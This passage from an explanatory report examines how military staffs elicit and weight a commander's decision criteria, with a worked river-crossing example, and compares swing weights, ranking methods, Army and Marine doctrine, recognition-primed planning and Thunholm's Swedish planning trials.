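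Commanders also like to set their own limits, such as "no more than 50 casualties", and these deserve more scrutiny. That limit would rule out a plan with 51 casualties even if the plan opened the crossing a day sooner and let everyone stay at home. The officer can ask whether any gain would make 51 acceptable. If the commander says yes, the supposed limit is a strong preference and belongs in the weights.

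Limits alone seldom narrow the options to one. Wall and MacKenzie describe a method that keeps every option with more than a minimum effectiveness and less than a maximum cost, and they note that several options often remain.

### When the range shrinks and the weight stays

Suppose the staff decides the time scale is too wide, since neither plan takes 72 hours or 24, and narrows it to run from 54 hours to 30, the two plans' own times. Plan A's value for time rises from 0.875 to 1, and Plan B's falls from 0.375 to 0. The staff keeps the old weights because the commander has approved them. Plan A now wins 0.60 to 0.52, although neither the plans nor the commander's priorities have changed.

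The mistake is in the weight. The commander gave 80 points for saving 48 hours, but the new range covers only 24. With a straight-line value function, half the range is worth half the points, so the time swing should fall to 40. The points then total 210, and Plan B wins again, by 0.62 to 0.52. In raw points, Plan B leads 130 to 110, the same 20-point lead it had under the original ranges.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's general rule is to multiply each weight by the factor by which its range has grown or shrunk in value, then divide by the new total so that the weights sum to 1. They cite a 1977 project on nuclear waste sites in which the analysts did this because the experts had set their weights over ranges much wider than the real sites covered. A staff can adjust weights this way without going back to the commander.

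Software that keeps producing plans would repeatedly cause this error if the ranges came from the plans on the screen. For example, Plan A might lead by 0.60 to 0.52 under the old weights when the software adds a hopeless plan that takes 72 hours. The time scale now runs from 72 to 30, Plan B's value for time rises to 0.43, and Plan B wins by 0.66 to 0.60. Ranges that the staff fixes beforehand don't change when a plan is added. A plan that lands outside them can score a little below 0 or above 1. Monat mentions analysts who allow this deliberately, scoring options against a "neutral" result and a "good" one.

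The staff could also ask the commander for new weights whenever a range changes, but people do this badly. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, students were told to take the ranges into account as they weighted six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a natural gas plant. They weighted the criteria again after the researchers changed one range. Of the 40 new weights from the 20 usable participants, 19 moved in the right direction, about as many as chance would produce, and only one was correct. The second experiment was much simpler, with three cars and two criteria. The researchers told 34 students that mileage was twice as important as the car's weight, then doubled every car's mileage and asked whether the importance weights should change. The ratio should have risen from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, but 24 of the students said the weights should stay the same.

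In later experiments, reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires with both of the methods tested. They devised an index that is 0 when people ignore a change of range and 1 when they correct for it fully. Monat reports that the average was 0.34.

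Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared ways of asking people for weights. Importance ratings did not respond to range. Swing weights did, though not enough. Monat puts Fischer's figures at 0.12 for importance ratings and 0.62 for swing weights. If the index is read roughly as the share of the needed correction a person makes, the difference can change which plan wins. A commander who made a third of the correction would cut the time swing from 80 points to about 67, and Plan A would still win. One who made 62 percent of it would cut the swing to about 55, and Plan B would win.

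Experienced people may be worse at adjusting weights to ranges. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, of which five found no sensitivity to range. Participants paid attention to the range only in the sixth, because it used made-up scales that they could not connect to anything they knew. A commander knows what casualties and hours mean, and may give them the same importance in every problem, whatever the range.

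Monat concludes that, since people think in terms of importance, analysts should ask for importance, use wide scales based on the person's experience, and give up swing weights. Monat suspects that using swing weights on wide scales would correct for range twice. This looks mistaken, because the weight has to match whatever range the value function uses, and a swing weight over the wide range corrects for that range only once. An importance rating matches the range only if the commander happens to be thinking of the same one.

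Monat's experiments don't settle the dispute. In one, 42 graduate students and staff chose among three cars. With experience-based scales and importance weights, all of them ranked the Saturn above the Cavalier. With narrow scales and swing weights, six ranked the Cavalier higher. Monat counts this as an error, but the Cavalier was $100 cheaper and only slightly worse on mileage and style, so preferring it isn't clearly irrational. Both the scale and the question changed between the two conditions, so nobody tested swing weights on wide scales, the combination a commander would use here. The experiments support the wide scales, and 67 percent of the participants found importance weights easier.

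Bad weights often do very little damage. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the participants' faulty weights led to a different best option than the correct weights did in only three of 40 cases. When two plans are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one also does little harm. The error matters more in the crossing, where a commander misled by the shrunken range would take Plan A over Plan B. On the commander's own scale, that is as bad as ten more casualties.

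### Other ways to get the weights

Trade-off questions ask the commander to match one change against another. The officer describes a crossing with 60 casualties and 72 hours, then asks how far casualties would have to fall to be as good as cutting the time to 24 hours. A commander with the weights above would say they must fall by 40, to 20. Three such questions are enough for four criteria. In Fischer's experiments the resulting weights responded best to range, at 0.63 to 0.78 on the index by Monat's account, though at the lower end they did only slightly better than swing weights. People also gave more weight to the most important criterion than they did with the other methods. For this commander that is casualties, so the error would favor Plan B. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt call such questions complex, often difficult to understand and seldom realistic. A commander might reasonably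 answer one or two as a check on the swing weights and skip the rest.

Ranking the swings requires much less of a commander than weighting them. In *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, a survey, Danielson (2023) notes that people often struggle to state exact trade-offs, especially when they are uncertain or have many criteria. SMARTER, a method that Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron published in 1994, needs only the order of the swings. It gives each criterion the average of all the weights that would fit that order. With four criteria, the weights are about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. In the crossing example, these weights put Plan B ahead by 0.67 to 0.53, so ranking the swings, which takes about a minute, would have led to the same choice.

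SMARTER uses only the rank order, so it loses how close the commander's answers were. This commander thinks the time swing is worth 80 percent of the casualty swing, but SMARTER gives it about half the weight. Someone who cared slightly more about casualties than about time would get the same weights as someone who cared ten times as much. The commander must also rank the swings, not the general importance of the criteria. Edwards had learned this from his earlier method, SMART, which ignored range in setting weights. In the 1994 paper, which Parnell and Trainor quote, he and Barron called SMART "not intellectually acceptable" for that reason.

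In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the commander compares every pair of criteria on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and a calculation turns the answers into weights. Four criteria require six comparisons, and ten require 45. These are more comparisons than the weights require, so they can reveal contradictions. If casualties count twice as much as time, and time twice as much as displacement, then casualties should count four times as much as displacement. The method measures how far the answers depart from this consistency.

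For a commander who has seen no plans, though, the method has two problems. Its usual questions are about importance and leave out the range, so even a perfectly consistent set of answers can fall into the range trap. In its standard form, it also scores options by comparing them with one another, so part of the work has to wait until the options exist, and adding an option can reorder the others. Hernandez (2015), in *A Customer Value Assessment Process for Ballistic Missile Defense*, rejects the method partly on these grounds and prefers models that assess values separately from ranking options, because people can then trace which factors drove the decision.

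Parnell and Trainor designed their swing weight matrix for groups that have to defend their weights to others. Each criterion goes in a cell, with the column showing how important it is and the row showing how much it varies. A few rules keep the weights consistent. A criterion must get more weight than another if it is higher on one of these two measures and at least equal on the other. The rules don't settle some pairs, such as a very important criterion that varies little and a less important one that varies a lot, and people have to use their judgment for those.

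In the Army's study for the 2005 round of base closures, which compared about 100 installations on 40 measures, three analysts with doctorates took several hours to decide that the columns should represent how hard it would be for the Army to change a feature. They put land for maneuvering tanks at the top because the Army could hardly buy more of it. When a senior official objected that urban combat training sites deserved more weight because of the war on terrorism, the analysts explained that the Army could build such a site at any base, and he accepted the original weight.

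That study also set its weights before it had the installations' scores. When the scores came in, the analysts left every criterion in its importance column but moved some up or down a row, because the scores varied more or less than they had expected. A staff should do much the same with a commander's weights, keeping the judgments of importance and correcting the estimates of variation. Using the matrix is slow the first time, and people can still ignore range. One of Parnell and Trainor's colleagues complained that people seem to understand variation when someone explains it, "and they forget".

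Sperling (2012), an Army colonel, adapted the matrix for leaders who have no options to compare. *Gentlemen We Are Out of Money…Now We Have to Think* describes how the Army's command in the Pacific used it to set priorities among the objectives of its campaign plan. The rows show how much each objective could improve, instead of how much the options vary. For example, a school system for sergeants may matter equally in two partner countries, but it gets a higher weight in the country without one, which has more to gain.

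A staff can estimate room for improvement before it has any plans, so this version suits early questioning. Sperling adds that leaders should ask why an objective has little room. The objective may be nearly complete, or a policy may be blocking it.

### Splitting a criterion and spreading the weight

Weights also depend on how finely the staff divides the criteria. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. An objective got significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods but was smaller with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

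One explanation is that people start with equal weights and then don't adjust them enough. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model on that idea and found support for it among employees of an electric utility. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* offers a related explanation, that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the criteria and understate how strong their preferences are.

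In the crossing, equal weights of 0.25 would give Plan A 0.51 and Plan B 0.66. Suppose a staff officer who likes Plan A splits time into "hours until the first vehicles cross" and "hours until the whole brigade is across", and both measures score the plans the same way. Five equal weights of 0.20 then give time a total of 0.40, and Plan B's lead falls from 0.15 to 0.02. A commander who adjusted those weights slightly could easily end up with Plan A. The officer need not have intended to favor Plan A, since people naturally go into more detail on what they know best.

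A commander who says that all the criteria matter equally has to say whether that means the individual measures or the headings they are grouped under. Wall and MacKenzie's radar example has one measure for availability, three for performance and two for ease of use. Equal weights on the six measures make performance three times as important as availability, while equal weights on the three headings make them equally important.

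Averaging can also produce near-equal weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over large groups tend toward even weights and don't describe how any individual behaves. Suppose three staff officers each put 0.7 on a different criterion and 0.1 on each of the other three. The averages are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which suggest mild agreement even though the officers disagree sharply. This effect weakens some of the evidence for splitting bias, and it can also mislead a headquarters that averages its staff's weights.

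Parnell and Trainor's procedure for groups avoids the worst of this problem. Each person spreads 100 points over the criteria, the people with the most unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on the order of the criteria. The group averages the weights only after that. Any remaining disagreement is recorded, and the analysts test whether it would change the choice.

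In the utility study, Jacobi and Hobbs took two sets of weights from each employee, one by working down through the headings and one from a flat list. An officer can check a single commander's weights the same way and ask about any criteria whose two weights differ widely.

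## How military doctrine sets criteria and weights

Military doctrine, the official guidance on how a force plans and fights, already includes rules for some of this questioning. The US Army has told its staffs to propose criteria, with weights, before they develop any plans, while the Marine Corps teaches its planners to wait until the plans exist. Both procedures take much less of a commander's time than an interview and a set of swing questions, but they also reveal much less about what the commander wants.

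### When the criteria are due

Army staffs used to choose and weight their criteria only after the war game, in the comparison phase, when they had already worked on the plans for hours or days. *Tactical Decision Making* (Davis, 1993), a thesis for the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes this sequence. After assigning weights, the staff filled in a decision matrix and recommended an option. Davis described the matrix as the means by which a staff justifies its recommendation to the commander. He also reviewed American and foreign doctrine and found no agreement on how to select or use criteria.

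By 2015 the Army was setting criteria earlier in the process. In that year's handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, developing them is the 17th of 18 steps in mission analysis, before the staff develops options. According to the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 6-0, 2014, amended 2016), setting criteria this early "helps to eliminate a source of bias" before the staff analyzes and compares its options. The Army didn't specify the bias, but the older sequence suggests one, since a staff that chooses its criteria last can choose the ones that favor the option it already prefers.

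Under the 2016 text, the staff presents its proposed criteria at the mission analysis briefing, where it tells the commander what it has learned about the task. The criteria are the last of 17 items on the briefing's outline, after the timeline and the schedule of planning sessions, and the Army asks the staff to cover the full outline only if there is time.

The commander issues planning guidance during the same stage, and can use it to rule out options or name preferred ones. A brigade commander might settle the criteria and tell the staff not to consider a downstream crossing at about the same time.

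The criteria can also change afterwards. Staffs compare options using criteria "refined" while they were developing those options, but every staff member must understand the criteria by the time of the war game.

In Marine Corps University's online lesson *COA Eval Criteria*, the commander specifies the criteria later, after the planning team has developed its options but before it wargames them. The Marine Corps Association likewise lists criteria among the results of developing options. The commander in the lesson wants to know how well each option generates tempo, how much risk it involves, whether logistics can support it, what political or international considerations it raises, how well it deals with the enemy's centers of gravity (the main sources of its strength), and how many friendly casualties it might cause. One of the lesson's suggested questions is how the options differ in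 estimated casualties, which planners can't answer until they have options.

| Procedure | When the staff or commander sets criteria | What the commander may have seen by then | Who proposes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army battalions, as Davis described them in 1993 | During comparison, after the war game | Developed options and war-game results | The staff |
| Marine Corps teaching | After option development, before the war game | Developed options | The commander |
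| Army manual as amended in 2016 | During mission analysis, with refinement during option development | Outline ideas, including the commander's own | The chief of staff |

The Marine timing lets a commander who knows that every plan leaves about the same supplies drop supply as a criterion and concentrate on what separates the plans. It also fixes the criteria before anyone knows which plan will do best in the war game. But it does not stop a commander who likes one plan on sight from choosing criteria that favor it. Army staffs may refine their criteria until the war game, so the two services differ less than their starting points suggest.

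The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) has since replaced the FM 6-0 chapter that contains the procedure described here. In the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, Rich Creed, who directed the office responsible for doctrine, said it had consolidated the key material from three manuals into two. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff guide from December 2020, still included an example of a decision matrix in its material on comparing options. But consolidating a manual can change its rules, so the 2016 wording shows how the Army designed the procedure and doesn't establish what a staff must do now.

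### Who sets the weights

Under the 2016 text, the chief of staff, who runs the staff on the commander's behalf, normally drafts both the criteria and the weights. In a smaller unit, the executive officer does this. The chief weights each criterion by its estimated importance, taking the commander's guidance into account, but may instead leave all the criteria equal. The commander can then approve the criteria and weights or adjust them "according to their own experience and vision".

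The quality of the chief's estimate depends on what the commander has said so far. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists what a commander's initial guidance should cover when a mission arrives, including time allocations, coordination with other units, movements to start and information to collect. The list does not include how many casualties the commander would accept to move faster. The Army recommends several informal meetings between the commander and key staff before the briefing. A chief who attends them may learn a great deal, but has to guess if the headquarters is too busy to hold them.

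Under this process, the chief of staff in the river crossing example might give time a weight of 2 and every other criterion a weight of 1, because the division's order stresses the deadline. The commander sees these weights on the last slide of a long briefing and nods. They are now officially the commander's, although the commander never compared hours with casualties. The interview described earlier would have found that this commander cares somewhat more about casualties than about time.

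A broader criticism of this division of labor, published by National Defense University Press (NDU Press, 2018), is that the commander's role in American planning has shrunk greatly, whatever the services' doctrine claims. Staffs prepare a briefing for almost every step, and a commander who took a full part in the work wouldn't need any of them. The same criticism applies to weights, since a commander who helped set them wouldn't need to be briefed on them.

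Staff officers also supply the scores, each ranking the options on the criteria in their own field. The logistics officer, for example, ranks them on logistics. If the staff can't agree on a recommendation, the chief of staff decides. The chief of staff may therefore draft the weights and later choose the recommended option, though the Army says the staff should tell the commander about any significant disagreement.

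In the Marine lesson, by contrast, the commander states the criteria in the first person, as a list without weights. The lesson is a script for students, so it shows only what the Marine Corps teaches. Still, the commander's own words come at the start of the process, as they would in elicitation.

Another weakness of the Army's method is that it asks for "relative importance," which Parnell and Trainor called inadequately defined because it leaves out the range of results at stake. The Army's sample criteria make the question harder to answer. They are simplicity, maneuver, fires (artillery and other weapons used from a distance), civil control and mass (concentrating combat power at the decisive point). Most of these describe how a plan works. A commander probably wants mass because it helps to win the fight with fewer losses, so Keeney would call it a means. None of the five is measured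 in casualties or hours, and a commander could approve them all without saying how many casualties would be acceptable for an earlier crossing.

### The Army's sample matrix

The sample matrix in FM 6-0 compares two options. For each criterion, the staff ranks the better option 1 and the other 2. It multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds the results for each option. The option with the lowest total is best.

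| Criterion | Weight | Option 1: rank | Option 1: weighted | Option 2: rank | Option 2: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maneuver | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fires | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Civil control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mass | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **11** | **7** | **10** |

Option 2 wins 7 to 8 without weights and 10 to 11 with them, but small changes can reverse the result. If the chief of staff gives mass a weight of 3, the options tie at 12. At 4, Option 1 wins 13 to 14, although neither plan has changed. Changing a single rank can have the same effect. With the original weights, Option 1 would win 10 to 11 if the officer responsible for fires decided it was slightly better after all.

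With two options, the arithmetic amounts to a weighted vote. Option 2 is better on criteria whose weights total 4 (1, 2 and 1), and Option 1 is better on criteria whose weights total 3 (1 and 2). The margin between the options' total scores is always the difference between these sums, no matter how much better an option is on any criterion.

Multiplying ranks by weights ignores how large the differences between plans are, as the river crossing shows. Plan B beats Plan A on casualties, displacement and supply, and loses on time. If the staff multiplies the ranks by the commander's points (100, 80, 50 and 20), Plan B wins by 330 to 420, where the lower score is better. Plan B also wins in the additive model. Suppose its advantages almost disappear, so that it results in 39 casualties against Plan A's 40, displaces 4,400 people against 4,500, and leaves 2.1 days of supply against 2, but still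 opens the crossing 24 hours later. The ranks stay the same, so Plan B still wins in the matrix by 330 to 420. In the additive model, Plan A now wins by 0.56 to 0.41, because this commander values a full day much more than one casualty, 100 people's homes and a couple of hours' supply combined.

The commander assigned points for the full move from worst to best on each scale. When the staff multiply those points by ranks, the points apply instead to the gap between first place and second, however small it is. The range trap from the previous section therefore arises on every criterion, and the staff can't correct for it because the ranks don't show how large the gaps were.

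Lance Brender, a retired Army major, suggests in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) that it might help to show the measurements behind a ranking. In his example, artillery could suppress enemy air defenses for 60 minutes, while a deception would prevent enemy fire for only 30. A planner could just rank artillery first, but the ranking would be the same if the deception worked for 59 minutes, even though the decision might be different.

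The Marine Corps also teaches a simpler matrix with no weights. In Marine Corps University's *Rank Comparison*, the staff ranks the options on each criterion, adds the ranks and favors the lowest total. According to the lesson, this minimizes perceptual bias and intuitive insight, but people still choose the criteria and assign the ranks. Without weights, every criterion also counts equally. The Marine commander's list includes both risk and friendly casualties, and a plan that saves lives would probably rank first on both, so casualties could count twice without anyone deciding that they should.

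### The errors the Army corrected in 2016

The notice accompanying the April 2016 amendment to FM 6-0 says the amendment "corrects errors in how to weight evaluation criteria" but doesn't describe them. Captain Jonathan Schropfer explained two common weighting errors in Army Chemical Review (2016), a professional journal for the Army's Chemical Corps.

Even when the lowest total wins, the most important criterion needs the largest weight, because a rank measures how far an option is from the ideal and the weight multiplies the penalty for falling short. Schropfer points out that giving this criterion the smallest weight, on the reasoning that small numbers are good, has the opposite of the intended effect.

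His example has two criteria, and the option with the lower total wins. Option A is better on the important criterion and Option B on the unimportant one, so both total 3 without weights. Doubling the important criterion gives A 4 and B 5, so A wins, as it should. Doubling the unimportant one instead gives A 5 and B 4, so B wins. A staff that made this mistake would give the commander the wrong recommendation even if the commander had stated the priorities clearly.

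Schropfer also warns against making one weight so large that the others stop mattering. In his example the weights are 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the lower total wins. Option A is better only on the criterion weighted 6, and Option B is better on the other three. Both total 18, and he expects the staff to break the tie in favor of Option A because it leads on the most important criterion. If the top weight is 5 instead, Option B wins with 16 to Option A's 17. He therefore recommends that the highest weight be at least 1 less than the sum of all the others.

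This rule stops a staff from accidentally letting one criterion decide the outcome, but it also stops a commander from doing so deliberately. Some commanders may care more about civilian deaths than about all the other criteria combined, and the rule keeps them from expressing that. The problem comes from ranking the options on each criterion, because a heavy weight then applies in full even to a lead of one casualty. If the staff instead scored options with real measures and fixed ranges, a heavy weight on a tiny difference would add very little to the total.

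Schropfer finds over-weighting most common when a staff uses three criteria or fewer. With three, doubling the weight of one already breaks his rule that a criterion must weigh less than the others combined. Brender's advice can therefore break the rule, because he recommends two to four criteria, preferably three, and allows one to count two or three times as much as another. Suppose a staff gives one risk to the mission a weight of 3 and two risks to its own troops weights of 1 each. If it ranks two options on each criterion, with 1 as the better rank, the option that better protects the mission wins by 7 to 8 even when it is worse for the troops on both other criteria. Since Brender always weights risks to the mission above risks to the force, the commander's view of the trade-off would never affect the result. Comparing measured reductions in risk, which he also allows, would at least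 let a large difference in losses count for more than a small one.

### What staffs do with the matrix

The Army's FM 6-0 calls the ranks and weights in the matrix potentially "highly subjective" and tells planners to avoid drawing conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights. It says comparing options one criterion at a time is "probably more useful" than comparing totals. A commander may follow the matrix or choose another option on personal judgment, and neither the comparison step nor the approval step requires an explanation.

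The Army cautions that judgments about weights often change while a staff examines the options closely, and that the preferred option may change with them. Its manual moved the criteria earlier in the process to remove bias, but it gives no test for telling whether a weight changed because the staff learned more or because someone wanted to help a favored option.

Comparing options criterion by criterion isn't foolproof, but it is safer than adding up ranks, because totals can hide a wrong rank. The manual's sample matrix ranks Option 1 first on civil control. In the sample list of advantages and disadvantages just before it, however, Option 1 has limited resources for establishing civil control in a town, while Option 2 can establish it quickly. The manual doesn't say that the two samples describe the same plans. If they do, the ranks are reversed, and correcting them would widen Option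 2's lead from one point to three.

The manual adds another set of standards at the comparison stage. The chosen option should pose the least risk to the force and the mission, leave the force well placed for future operations, give subordinates room for initiative, keep flexibility for surprises, provide the most secure environment for civilians and support the force's public messages. The manual gives these standards no weights, and several could conflict, so a staff could use them to justify a plan that scored lower in the decision matrix.

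Brender writes that choosing an option feels redundant to staffs that habitually produce the plan the commander directed, "with two throwaways". Throwaways are weak plans included so that there appears to be a choice. He bases this on his experience teaching the planning process and gives no figures for how often it happens. Davis's remark that the matrix serves to justify a recommendation is consistent with this account, but it describes the matrix's purpose and doesn't show that any particular staff rigged one.

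Setting criteria early does little to guard against throwaway options, because a favorite will beat two weak plans on almost any criteria. A throwaway can also change which of two serious options wins. Suppose a staff adds a third option to the Army's sample matrix, where the lowest total wins. The new option ranks last on every criterion except mass, where it ranks second. Option 2 drops from second to third on mass, which raises its weighted total from 10 to 12. Option 1 stays at 11 and now wins, even though the new option, with a total of 19, had no chance of being chosen. When software keeps adding plans, ranks are therefore as vulnerable as ranges taken from the plans on the screen.

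Brender wants staffs to develop three real options, partly because the two that lose can become backup plans or believable deceptions. His method begins in mission analysis, where planners list what could stop the mission, think of several general ways to counter each danger, and build different options from different counters. The same risks later serve as the criteria. This resembles Keeney's idea of using objectives to create options as well as to judge them, and it makes throwaway options harder to produce. But he leaves the degree of weighting "completely at the planner's discretion", which moves that decision further from the commander than the Army does. He also leaves out anything planners can't count, such as public sentiment, so a staff using his method would have to consider separately the townspeople's anger at losing their homes.

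A more basic problem, according to observers at the Army's training centers, is that many staffs can't carry out the process well. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in its 2015 handbook that units' ability to plan in detail had declined significantly and that they often omitted steps when time was short. Most trainers think leaving out a step entirely is the wrong response. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced another handbook meant to reverse negative trends in planning. He reports that commanders and staffs do better in training-center exercises when they have trained in the process beforehand. Neither handbook's introduction covers how often staffs skip the criteria, but the step is easy to skip because it comes near the end of mission analysis and at the bottom of the briefing outline.

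When time is extremely short, FM 6-0 allows the commander to direct the staff to develop a single option, and states that the choice is then often intuitive. Criteria can still test whether that option is good enough, but the staff has no other option to compare it with.

During an operation, staffs commonly use a faster method. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* explains that this method seeks a timely and effective solution within the commander's intent, while the full process seeks the best one. The faster method saves time by skipping the development of decision criteria and the comparison of options. A commander who turned to planning software during a fight would then have a statement of intent to judge the plans by, but no weights.

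## What commanders cannot say before they see a plan

The commander in the river crossing gave 80 points to opening the crossing 48 hours sooner, against 100 for having 50 fewer casualties. The staff can rely on those numbers only if they reflect a preference the commander already had, and many researchers doubt that people have such preferences ready to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson helped develop the idea of constructed preference, which holds that people often form a preference while answering a question or making a choice, out of whatever comes to mind at the time. If the commander did that, the 80 might have been 60 had the officer asked differently, and it may change when the plans arrive.

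Other researchers believe that people have underlying preferences and discover them through thought and experience. That would help a staff officer, because good questions could bring those preferences out. But both camps expect preferences to emerge while people consider their options, and early elicitation happens before there are any options to consider.

### How the question changes the answer

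People sometimes switch from one option to another just because the question is worded differently, which researchers call a preference reversal. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, asked 204 students to imagine that they had booked two beach vacations and had to give one up. One destination had superb features and terrible ones, such as gorgeous beaches and very cold water, while the other was average throughout. Some students circled the booking they would keep and others the one they would cancel, though the decision was the same. Among students who had not prepared for the choice, 64 percent preferred the average destination when choosing what to keep, but only 44 percent did when choosing what to cancel.

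An interviewer can't simply correct for this effect, because its direction varied in earlier experiments, apparently depending on which kind of option people found more attractive overall. A staff officer who asks which swing the commander would take first might get a different order from one who asks which the commander would give up first, and neither officer could tell which order was right.

Irrelevant details can also affect choices. In another of Carlson and Bond's studies, students chose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. Unprepared students were about four times as likely to pick the cheaper one if the page had pictures of dollar bills in its corners instead of clouds. Similarly, a commander could give more points to displacement after a briefing that opens with photographs of the occupied town, or to casualties after one that opens with a map of enemy artillery.

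An interview partly creates the weights that the officer writes down, even if the commander answers honestly. A commander who has seen no plans also has little to check the answers against. It is easier to accept 1.2 hours per casualty as a general rate than to accept it in a plan that applies it to a particular company on a particular road.

Waiting for the plans doesn't solve the problem, though, because the students in these studies could see both options. Carlson and Bond also had some students choose between two hotels and showed others a third that was clearly worse than one of the two. The hotel that was better than the third was much more popular with the students who saw all three. Software that writes dozens of plans will often produce a slightly worse copy of a good one, and the copy could make the good one more attractive to the commander even if nobody uses a decision matrix.

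### Recognizing a plan instead of choosing one

Experienced commanders often don't compare options at all. Gary Klein, a psychologist, studied how fire commanders make rapid decisions, and in 1989 he and two colleagues presented the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an experienced person recognizes a familiar kind of situation, and a workable action comes to mind. The person then imagines carrying it out to see whether it would succeed in this case. They adjust the action if it has a flaw and move on to another only if the flaw is too serious to fix, without ever scoring two options on the same criteria.

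A brigade commander who has crossed rivers before might look at the map and think of crossing at the downstream site, with smoke to hide the bridge. The commander then imagines fuel trucks sinking into the soft far bank and decides to send engineers over first to lay matting. An hour earlier, the commander would probably not have listed "firm ground on the far bank" as a criterion. In Keeney's terms, though, firm ground is a means to speed and low casualties, and the commander could have named those ends from the start.

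Klein and three colleagues later found that the first move skilled chess players think of is usually a good one. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab replicated the result and also found that when skilled decision-makers dropped their first idea for a later one, the later idea was significantly worse. A commander who checks an instinctive plan against a list of weights might therefore give up a better plan for one that scores well.

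Evidence from headquarters is similar. Bryant (2005), in *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures*, reviewed the research for Canada's defense research agency and found that expert planning teams, on their own, depart from the prescribed analytical steps and rely more on recognition. He suggests that staffs commit to a single option early, judge it as a whole more than factor by factor, and use the war game to coordinate the plan instead of evaluating it. Weighted criteria play little part in such a process, although Bryant wants staffs to examine their assumptions explicitly.

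Klein and John Schmitt, a retired Marine captain, had already turned recognition into a planning procedure, the Recognition Planning Model. They based it on their observations of Army, Marine and Navy command exercises. The commander names a preferred plan while the staff is still working out the mission. The staff fills in the details, looks for flaws and wargames the plan against what the enemy might do. If it holds up, it becomes the plan. If the staff finds another plan that seems much better, they imagine what would happen under each instead of scoring both on common criteria.

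The Army tried the procedure at Fort Leavenworth in 2003, in a two-week experiment with a makeshift brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving ones. After two days of training, the staff used it for five days, first for offensive operations in a Caspian Sea scenario and then for a stability and support mission. Participants estimated that it took at least 30 percent less time than the Army's usual process, but that figure did not come from a timed comparison. Some also felt that they had rushed through mission analysis, the step where a staff would ask about objectives, to get to the plan.

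The procedure includes a "commander's interview", in which staff members and subordinate commanders question the commander about the reasoning behind the preferred plan. This should help the staff understand the plan, but because the commander already prefers it by then, nobody can tell whether the reasons led to the plan or followed from it.

### The Swedish trials

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in psychology, ran the most careful comparisons. He had struggled to apply the planning methods he was taught because "you never finished in time", he said in the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the armed forces* (2021). The Swedish Army's model had 21 steps before anyone wrote an order. Thunholm's *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (2000) describes how officers learned to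 develop at least two enemy options and three of their own, judge their own against a set of selection factors and recommend one. He thought they spent too long comparing options and too little time understanding the situation.

His alternative, Planning Under Time pressure, builds on Klein and Schmitt's procedure but doesn't start from the commander's preferred plan. The commander first works out what the force has to achieve and draws the goal on a map overlay. The staff then studies the situation, and the commander and planners sketch one or more rough ideas. They define success factors, the conditions that will decide whether this operation succeeds, only after sketching these ideas. They then develop one plan in detail, test it by simulation and decide.

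Thunholm puts the goal before any plan and the success factors after the first sketches, whereas military criteria often mix the two. A factor starts as a general principle, such as surprise, and becomes specific as the planners learn more. His example of a specific factor is the chance of a concealed advance and attack by a mechanized battalion east of a particular lake on a particular day, which nobody could write down before thinking of the attack.

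Thunholm accepts that some people cannot say even what they want to achieve until they have pictured their units and how they might use them. He allows this but warns them not to start work on the plan itself, because that could fix their thinking too soon.

*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarizes two experiments in which Thunholm compared his model with the Swedish Army's. Planning was significantly faster with his model. The two models led to decisions of the same average quality in one experiment, and his led to better decisions on an objective measure in the other. Officers using his model were more confident and felt less time pressure. They rated it 5.1 for use in realistic conditions, against 2.7 for the Army's model. In a comparison of division-level planning groups, those who followed a version of Klein and Schmitt's procedure planned about 20 percent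 faster, and their plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation.

These results are favorable, but Thunholm designed the model he was testing, and his summary gives no sample sizes. Confidence and high ratings also don't show that a plan is good. The experiments do support his more modest conclusion that officers can save time without planning worse if they skip comparing several options. They don't show whether commanders should state their goals early. Thunholm's model begins with the goal, but he compared whole planning models, so the effect of that step can't be isolated.

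Thunholm found that officers varied widely in when they settled on a plan, and that 90 percent did so before the model's decision step. A staff officer can question the commander before the software shows any plans and still be too late, because the commander may have thought of one while reading the order. The weights recorded might then already fit that plan. To reduce this risk, the officer can question the commander as soon as the mission arrives, ask whether the commander already has a plan in mind, and record the answer.

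### Criteria that change during grading

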